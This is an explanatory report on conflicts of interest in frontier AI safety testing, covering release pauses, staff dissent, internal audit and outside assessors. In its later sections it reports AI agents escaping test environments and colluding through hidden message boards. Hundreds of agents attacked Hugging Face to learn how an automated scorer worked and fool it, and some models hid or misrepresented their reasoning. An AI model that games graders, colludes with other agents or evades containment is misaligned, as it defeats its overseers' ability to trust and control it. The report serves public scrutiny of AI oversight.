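Current and former staff who speak to reporters are more likely to be unhappy than those who don't, so their accounts can't show how common rushed testing was. But the accounts fit a later disclosure by OpenAI, which told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

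### Delays, pauses and unwelcome findings

Companies have also accepted delays for safety. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. An unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal hacking test, eWeek reports. From September 20 to October 1, the company halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Even an eleven-day pause is costly for a company with so much expensive hardware and rivals close behind.

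Anthropic's November postponement of its next model was for six weeks, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei said the delay could continue "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes it as a pause in general releases of new advanced models.

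*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay announcing the delay, argues that AI's risks depend partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back" when something looks wrong. Anthropic also had a reputation to protect. Nolan notes that it faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies.

Companies sometimes delay or limit a release at a government's request or direction. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government had asked it to. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such releases may look cautious, but they are not evidence about the companies' own assessors.

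Developers also publish findings that could hurt them. Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" without safeguards, and OpenAI placed Astra in its highest danger category for hacking. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibilities that its models have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch mistakes but is hardly independent, because Claude is one of the models being assessed.

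These examples show that companies do not always hide bad news or put the launch first. However, both of OpenAI's pauses followed events that were hard to explain away, and a model that escapes its restrictions threatens the company as well as the public. Commercial pressure can influence an assessment more easily when the evidence is ambiguous. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that this required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As an extra precaution, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. The decision may have been correct, but nobody could detect a small bias in this sort of judgement.

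### Error, haste or conflict of interest

Proving that a conflict of interest caused a bad judgement would require knowing what the same people would have decided with nothing at stake. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI may have trusted the users' response because doing so was good for business, because numbers seem more reliable than hunches, or because nobody had built the right test. Each explanation fits everything OpenAI has disclosed.

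Errors that consistently favour launching could suggest commercial pressure rather than honest mistakes. If honest mistakes were equally likely to favour launching and waiting, the chance that ten would all favour launching would be 1 in 1,024. But outsiders learn about a dangerous model that a company wrongly launched far more often than about a safe one that it wrongly held back. Ten publicly known mistakes that all favoured launching would therefore be weak evidence of commercial pressure, because companies may also have made the opposite mistake without outsiders learning of it.

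Haste is also hard to separate from commercial pressure, because companies often set deadlines in response to competition. If an honest assessor misses a danger for lack of time, whoever chose the launch date caused the error, and checking the assessors for bias won't reveal it.

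## What happens when a company's researchers disagree with its release plans?

Researchers who disagree with a release can object, resign or go public, but at the leading AI companies they can rarely stop it. Their disagreements still matter to outsiders, because the people who test a model may know whether a deadline or a commercial interest influenced the result. Most well-documented disputes happened at OpenAI, and few were about a single release. Staff more often argued about the company's priorities and whether they could trust its leaders.

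### What it costs to object

The easiest option for researchers is to object internally. A tester can tell a manager that a result looks worrying, or say so in the report that goes to the decision-makers. The company can listen and still launch, as OpenAI did when expert testers felt uneasy about its GPT-4o update.

A researcher can stop a release by refusing to sign off only if the company's rules require that researcher's signature, and even OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto. If a junior researcher refuses to sign an assessment, a manager may give the work to someone else.

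A researcher can also appeal to the board, which can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. But this bypasses the people who decide the researcher's pay and promotion, and the board gets most of its information from those same people.

A researcher who resigns loses their salary, their influence over the next model and often a lot of money in shares. AI companies commonly grant shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. For example, a researcher who receives $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years, and resigns after two and a half, keeps $2.5 million and loses $1.5 million.

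Until May 2024, leaving OpenAI could put the vested shares at risk too. Willison (2024) quotes the news site Vox, which reported that the exit agreement banned former staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, or from acknowledging the ban. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. The researcher in the example would have had to give up the right to criticise OpenAI or risk losing $2.5 million.

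Altman apologised, and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Days later, leaked documents showed that he and other executives had signed papers containing such terms, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. His signature weakens his claim that he didn't know about the provision, though it doesn't prove that he read it. OpenAI later released most former staff from the terms, which could have kept people quiet even if the company never enforced them.

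Researchers who go public while still employed can lose their jobs. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety there, for leaking information. Reporting to a regulator is more discreet, but ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and releasing a dangerous model may not break any law.

### The departures that led to Anthropic

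Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020, six months after the company began selling access to GPT-3. Nearly a dozen colleagues went too, and together they founded Anthropic. OpenAI (2020) announced Amodei's departure on friendly terms and said it expected the group's new project to "focus less on product development and more on research" (quoted in the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*).

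Amodei has since explained the split in similar terms. In Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said the group believed more strongly than most colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that making them safe would take more than scale. He added that the group trusted one another. In June 2026 he said there was no point in arguing with people "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", according to Business Today (2026).

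A Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima also describes quarrels over power and credit. When Altman asked Amodei to stay, Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he could not work with Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which research AI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

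These accounts describe a dispute over who should run the company and what its purpose was, rather than whether to release a particular model. By leaving, the group could write its own safety rules, but it also became a strong new competitor to OpenAI. By 2026 Anthropic was citing competition as a reason to drop its unconditional promise to pause.

### When the board agreed with the critics

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever and several other directors lost their seats. The board could not run the company without its employees, so an appeal to the board can fail even when the board agrees.

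Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced sworn testimony about these events in spring 2026. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that former director Tasha McCauley said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Former chief technology officer Mira Murati said Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company became more focused on products while she was there and that she worried the new directors had less safety experience than the old ones.

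At the trial, Musk's lawyer also contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was assuming the lawyer's account was true, so his testimony is not evidence that it happened.

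The judge had told the lawyers that the case was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI tested its models properly. Both sides also had money at stake. Musk owns a competing AI company, and Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who testified for the defence, confirmed that his shares were worth more than $10 million, The American Bazaar (2026) reports.

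### The Superalignment team's missing computers

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised that, over the following four years, it would devote to the problem 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July. Researchers need this computing power, often called compute, to train and study models.

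OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to the 20% of computing power it was promised, according to six people who spoke to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI set each team's computing budget every quarter, and managers routinely rejected Superalignment's requests for more. Five of the sources said the shortage worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, when the team lost Sutskever's influence. Another said the shortage had existed from the start.

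Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20% of computing that OpenAI had promised. It could have meant 20% of the July 2023 total in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team after ten months. The announcement had also said that other teams would contribute to the work, so some of their computing might have counted toward the 20%.

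Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the team's computing power could have become small compared with what the company used for other work. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, 5% of the 2023 amount would have been only about 0.6% of the total in the fourth year. For outsiders to be able to check the pledge, OpenAI would have had to set a yearly amount and publish how much the team received.

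Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune (2024) reports that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point". OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained on his team.

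Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They also defended a different approach, which emphasised testing models under development over theories about controlling future ones. The scientific disagreement was legitimate, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI announced a large commitment and then, according to the sources, gave the team so little. The chips Leike wanted could also train and run products, so every refusal favoured work that might earn money sooner.

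Other safety staff left that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI remained by August. He described people "individually giving up" rather than leaving together. Some turnover is normal in a fast-growing industry, so the figure would be more informative if compared with the departure rate of OpenAI's other research teams. Fortune (2024) also reported that in October the company broke up its AGI Readiness team, which studied how to prepare for human-level AI.

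### A right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024), asking for protection when they criticise their employers. They argue that companies know much more about their models' dangers than they have to disclose, so employees are among the few people who can hold them to account.

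The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asks AI companies to make four commitments. A company would not enforce bans on criticism about risk or punish such criticism by taking away vested shares. It would let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It would allow open criticism as long as staff protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

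The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because confidential details about a dangerous model could help attackers or competitors. To partly address this concern, the signatories agree that staff should avoid disclosing more than necessary and should first use an anonymous reporting process, once an adequate one exists. The letter does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate.

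The signatures support their point about fear. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four current ones signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name.

### Advertising, unpublished research and openness

Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in September 2025 because he wanted the company to be more open about its research. His farewell message described a tension between doing rigorous research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* cites a Wired report that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. At least one other teammate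 reportedly left over the same dispute. A company that holds back unwelcome findings on jobs could also hold back findings on safety.

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* reports that she feared OpenAI would be tempted to exploit what users had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs, and that she didn't trust it to keep its promises. Her concern was how the new income would affect OpenAI's later decisions, rather than advertising in itself, so testing the current product could not have resolved it.

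Some researchers leave for reasons other than safety. Jerry Tworek, who led the development of OpenAI's o1 model, left in January 2026 to try research that was "hard to do at OpenAI", according to TechBriefly (2026). Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT responds to distressed users, moved to Anthropic. A move to a competitor may reflect a disagreement, a better offer or both.

Researchers can also want a company to release more than its managers will allow. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argued publicly for years that companies should publish their models. He left to start his own company after Mark Zuckerberg had begun to favor open releases less, but before Meta released Muse Spark without its weights. LeCun said he wanted to pursue a different kind of AI, so his departure is weak evidence of a dispute over releases.

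### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's computers. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It warns that AI may soon speed up AI research beyond people's ability to control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

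The letter had 1,324 signatures by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. Signing was therefore much less risky than criticising an employer, yet 267 of the 1,134 signatures were anonymous when the GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

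The letter doesn't ask any company to slow down now, which made it easier for people with different views to sign. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they did not want a pause but wanted one to be possible (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI saying that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping, while Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.

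Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the letter was too mild. He argued that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz replied that a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures.

Mowshowitz also quotes a count by Andrew Trask that compares the signatures with each company's staff on LinkedIn.

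| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares don't measure how many employees agree with the letter. The totals include people in jobs far from research, and some who agreed may not have wanted to sign. The companies' shares are also hard to compare, because signing was easier for Anthropic's staff once their chief executive had signed.

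The letter is better evidence of what insiders expect than of conflict with their employers. A company loses less by slowing down if its competitors have to slow down too, and a company that is ahead might keep its lead. Executives could therefore sign without giving anything up, and none of them promised to delay a model.

### Models that some staff don't want released

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that by November 2026 many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had proved difficult or impossible to contain in some tests.

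The sources said that developers reward models for passing tests, and that more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward. Researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but the sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning, which makes a good test result harder to trust.

Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models for internal use. That would prevent misuse by customers, but it wouldn't stop a model from escaping during a test, and outsiders would know even less about the model. The company could still use the model to speed up its own research, so it would keep much of the commercial benefit.

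Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their leaders no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. In their replies, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied that staff were worried. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even against its own interests, citing its recent delay in training a new model.

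Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but few compared with the roughly 16,000 people who work at the two companies, and some of the sources may not be employees. The report is good evidence of a serious argument, but it can't show how many people are on each side or whether the worried employees are right about any particular model.

### How much a dissenter's word is worth

Dissenting researchers often know things that outsiders can't find out, such as which tests a company skipped or which requests it refused. But the number who speak publicly doesn't reliably show how many object. Suppose 40 researchers think a release is unsafe and each has a 5% chance of saying so publicly. On average, two will speak, the same number as if only four objected and each had a 50% chance.

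Employees' silence is also hard to interpret, because they may know of no serious problem or may be staying quiet to protect their shares. In June 2024, amid resignations at OpenAI and the right-to-warn letter, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that most employees seemed content and that jobs there were still highly sought after.

Owning shares usually gives employees a reason to keep quiet, so their criticism is more believable when it puts those shares at risk. Leike criticised OpenAI while its old exit terms were still in force. Achiam signed "Pacing the Frontier" two months after confirming his $10 million stake, but he risked little because it had OpenAI's endorsement. Former employees who join a competitor may gain from damaging their old company's reputation. Outsiders should therefore give most weight to claims that records could confirm, such as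 how much computing power a team received, and less to general impressions of a company's culture.

Resignations can also change later risk assessments. If four of ten assessors think a model is too dangerous and three of those four leave, only one of the remaining seven still objects. As a group, the assessors will then look much more confident about the model, even though none of them has changed their mind.

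## Can internal auditors or outside assessors remove the conflict?

Internal auditors and outside assessors can remove parts of the conflict, but in late 2026 an AI company still usually decides who assesses its models, what the assessors may see and whether to release a model. Proposed remedies include changing who pays or chooses the assessors and giving them better access. None of these is enough if the company can ignore the assessors' findings.

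### Auditors on the payroll

Internal auditors check whether a company's own controls work. If its rules forbid releasing a "high risk" model without safeguards, the safety team tests the safeguards. Internal auditors then check whether the tests were sound, whether the right people saw the results and whether anyone overrode the rule. Banks and listed companies routinely have such teams. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe what such a team could do at an AI developer.

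The head of internal audit reports to the board, not to the executives who build and sell the models, and the board approves the audit plan. At Meta, for example, Alexandr Wang led the division that built Muse Spark and also helped decide its risk category. An internal auditor could tell the board about this conflict.

Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it or the way the company makes decisions. Findings about the model go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around its safeguards. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and produce findings that last longer, but can give false reassurance. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, yet it had left a known security flaw unpatched.

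The conclusions auditors can reach depend on the evidence they see. Policies and organisation charts show only what a company intends to do. Auditors need interviews and incident records to learn whether staff do it, and logs and test results to check the model. Professional standards call for unrestricted access, but a developer has good reason to limit how many people can access its model weights. According to Gomez and colleagues, auditors who lack the necessary evidence should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the gaps affect their conclusions.

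Audits can also be too slow to keep up with releases. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company with a yearly audit would launch about three between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, about half the time between launches.

A company can employ its auditors or hire an outside firm. In-house auditors understand the systems better and can see secret material more safely, but they may own shares, and some may have helped design the controls they check. An outside firm looks more independent, though it may hope to sell the same client other services. Gomez and colleagues favour an employed head of audit who brings in outside specialists.

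Internal audit can stop executives from being the only judges of their own work, but it doesn't remove the company's interest in the result, because the directors who receive the report are also responsible for the company's success. The public usually doesn't read the report.

### What a board can stop

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power than the company's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can order extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release. The committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI. But the foundation held about a quarter of the company's shares after that agreement, so it also benefits when OpenAI does well.

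The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, but they have only a limited say over releases. They mainly elect directors, and the founders and employees together can overrule them.

Both bodies also depend on managers and staff for information. A committee can't halt a release over a test result it never hears about. Such a body could use its powers more effectively if an outside assessor could report to it directly.

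### The terms outsiders accept

Developers use outside assessors for several purposes, not all of which provide a check on the company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, lists three: confirming the company's work by repeating or reviewing its tests, applying the assessors' own methods, and supplying expertise and staff that the company lacks. Faculty's work on Meta's biological tasks was largely of the third kind. Such help can improve an assessment a great deal, but the company remains in charge of it.

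The Forum also says assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary. That protects secrets, but assessors often can't know which documents matter until they have read them. If the company decides what is necessary, it can keep an assessor away from a problem without refusing a request outright.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside assessors. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements and must get written approval before they publish their work. OpenAI says it reviews the work for confidentiality and accuracy. The published terms treat an unreleased model's outputs as confidential, along with any work an assessor produces by using the model. An assessor who discovered a danger before launch would therefore need OpenAI's permission to warn the public.

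OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It never makes payment depend on the result, but an assessor may still want to be hired again, which can discourage a harsh report even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose an assessor earns $3 million a year from a developer and expects the work to continue for five more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing that work from 10% to 40%, it costs the assessor an expected $4.5 million.

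### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A contract can also keep a funder's identity secret. In November 2024, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it kept mostly secret so that models could not learn the answers. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

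Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had barred the group from revealing its partnership with OpenAI until around o3's launch. He said Epoch AI should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems, some of whom had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them.

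There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that customers could use and reported a score of about 10%, which was awkward for OpenAI, its funder. That score isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different set of problems.

The secrecy still did damage, because until December 20 readers couldn't know that a company whose models the benchmark would test had paid for it. Even then the disclosure was easy to miss, because Epoch AI made it in an updated version of the FrontierMath paper. Epoch AI now states on its *Support us* page that it created the benchmark with OpenAI and receives money from large AI companies, including Google. Disclosure lets readers allow for a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

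### METR, Apollo Research and the UK's institute

METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, does more than most to avoid company money. Donations provide most of its funding, and it takes none from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. In an earlier account of the group's conflicting incentives, METR's founder described a looser rule that let junior employees donate as long as they provided less than half of its funding (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*).

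METR's access to companies has improved since its first tests. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the group as saying that it should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

In early 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) used inside the companies could start running without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the companies gave access to their most capable internal models. They had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact information about themselves or leave the pilot without anyone announcing it. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth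 company took part and left.

METR refused fees but still needed companies' cooperation, and it was unusually frank about the effect. It said that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and that it set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions. METR said that its need for good relations had influenced these choices, though a careful editor might make the same cuts anyway.

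Apollo Research faces similar limits. It had access to the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini during testing, but only for a limited time and at a limited rate, according to Gomez and colleagues. OpenAI also reviewed Apollo's report on an earlier model, o1, before publication. Apollo has worked for Meta and Thinking Machines Lab too, so no single developer controls all its work, but it still needs developers to invite it back.

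The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so it doesn't depend on developers for money, but it needs them to provide early access to models. The government also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. The institute helps fund METR, so the two are not entirely independent of each other.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers during a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days in OpenAI's offices. The terms of the investigation differed from those of OpenAI's usual contracts and METR's pilot.

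| | OpenAI's usual contract | Four-company pilot | OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Money or free model use on offer | None | None, but about $400,000 of free model use |
| Model access | Early versions, sometimes without safeguards | Most capable internal models | Records of the main model, not the model itself |
| Control over the report | OpenAI approves publication | Companies redact, but do not approve | OpenAI redacts |

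METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed that an automated scorer would check their methods. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

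This finding was valuable because many people had assumed that the agents were stealing answers. The investigators reached it by reading the agents' reasoning, which no outsider could have done without OpenAI's help. OpenAI had first planned a two-day visit, with about 285 records chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied nearly 1,200 records selected more broadly, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR says the later visits greatly deepened its understanding.

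But OpenAI set the dates covered, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the agents' use of secret message boards during training since May and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The two sides also agreed on seven questions, none of which covered whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its own investigation was any good. OpenAI requested one of the seven, whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was fair and the answer was yes, but that answer shifts some of the blame to the test's designers.

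Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until about a week after it happened. This is perhaps the most damaging fact about the company's monitoring, and it came from OpenAI's own report, published the same day, because the outside investigators' narrow scope gave them no mandate to look into it.

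OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work. It let METR publish only 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than 100. METR paraphrased others and said that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some judgement calls during drafting, but it stood by its substantive claims.

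The team also faced a conflict of interest that no auditor of company accounts has faced. The records were too long for three people to read, so the team relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model. According to the web version from Redwood Research, the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and the team could not rule out deliberate deception. Using a rival company's model for part of the analysis would have been a useful check.

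Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* online disagreed about how independent the investigation was. One argued that nobody should call it independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and controls future access. Another thought it much better than a report from the company alone, which seems right for the questions METR was allowed to answer. But the investigation provides no evidence either way on whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, so it would be wrong to cite it as showing that they were.

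### How much confidence an audit can give

An "audit" can mean a week of testing or a year of inspection. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* to describe how much confidence a reader can place in a result.

Level 1 audits match the industry's best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At level 2, they see more private information, take less on trust and examine risks across the whole company. Level 3 goes further in the same direction, and at level 4 auditors can rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. The paper recommends level 1 for leading developers generally, and level 2 in the near future for the most advanced. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

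A level measures how strong the evidence is, not how safe the model is, so a level 2 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. The scale would also make it harder for a company to present a brief test as a thorough inspection. But readers would need to know an audit's scope as well as its level, because access can vary by subject. In the OpenAI investigation, METR had deep access to one subject and none to others.

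Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and use standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation from those who do poor work. In the United States, a public board already inspects the firms that audit listed companies.

The people making these proposals have interests too. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which would gain influence if audits became normal. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI and now runs the auditing institute AVERI. AVERI's funders include an AI insurance firm and current and former staff of leading developers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

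### Assessors with a desk inside

An embedded assessor works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the best way to examine dangers that arise before a release, when staff and other AI systems are already using a model. Someone who tests a model only through an API can't tell whether the company's alarms work or anyone responds to them.

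METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities Anthropic had not known about. The OpenAI investigation was the second. Dario Amodei has since said Anthropic is "unilaterally committing" to host embedded assessors on a continuing basis, and Sam Altman has promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support.

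Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The assessors would see what the company's own risk staff see, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing a request. It could remove sensitive details but not findings that were merely unfavourable, and the assessors would say whether any cuts affected their conclusions. They would take serious or unresolved concerns to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to a government.

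These terms would have fixed much of what was wrong with METR's six days at OpenAI. The team could have followed the evidence back to May and examined the safeguards. Continuous access also makes it harder for a company to prepare for a visit or hide a bad month.

An assessor who spends a year beside the same engineers may come to trust them too much, for the same reasons that employees do. Rotating assessors between companies would reduce this risk, but each newcomer would need time to learn the systems, and developers would worry about assessors revealing their secrets to rivals. A company that admits assessors voluntarily can also end the arrangement. Amodei and Altman have promised to let assessors in, but that promise doesn't commit them to keeping the assessors after a damaging report.

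### Changing who chooses and who pays

Other proposals change the relationship between the assessor and the company. Each removes a different source of pressure.

| Design | Conflict it removes | Conflict it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer no longer certifies itself | The verifier wants to keep its client |
| Pooled funding | No single developer controls the fee | Developers may still choose a lenient assessor |
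| Assignment by a neutral body | Developers can't shop for leniency | Assessors may want industry jobs later |
| Public assessors | The assessor needs no fees from developers | The government may want its own AI industry to win |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer loses money if it underrates a danger | The insurer has little reason to care about harm above its limit |

Licensed verifiers have the most political support. A government would set the safety results it wants and license private organisations to check whether developers achieve them. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, says this would separate the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) defends a bill in Congress on similar grounds, noting that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve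 a clean audit.

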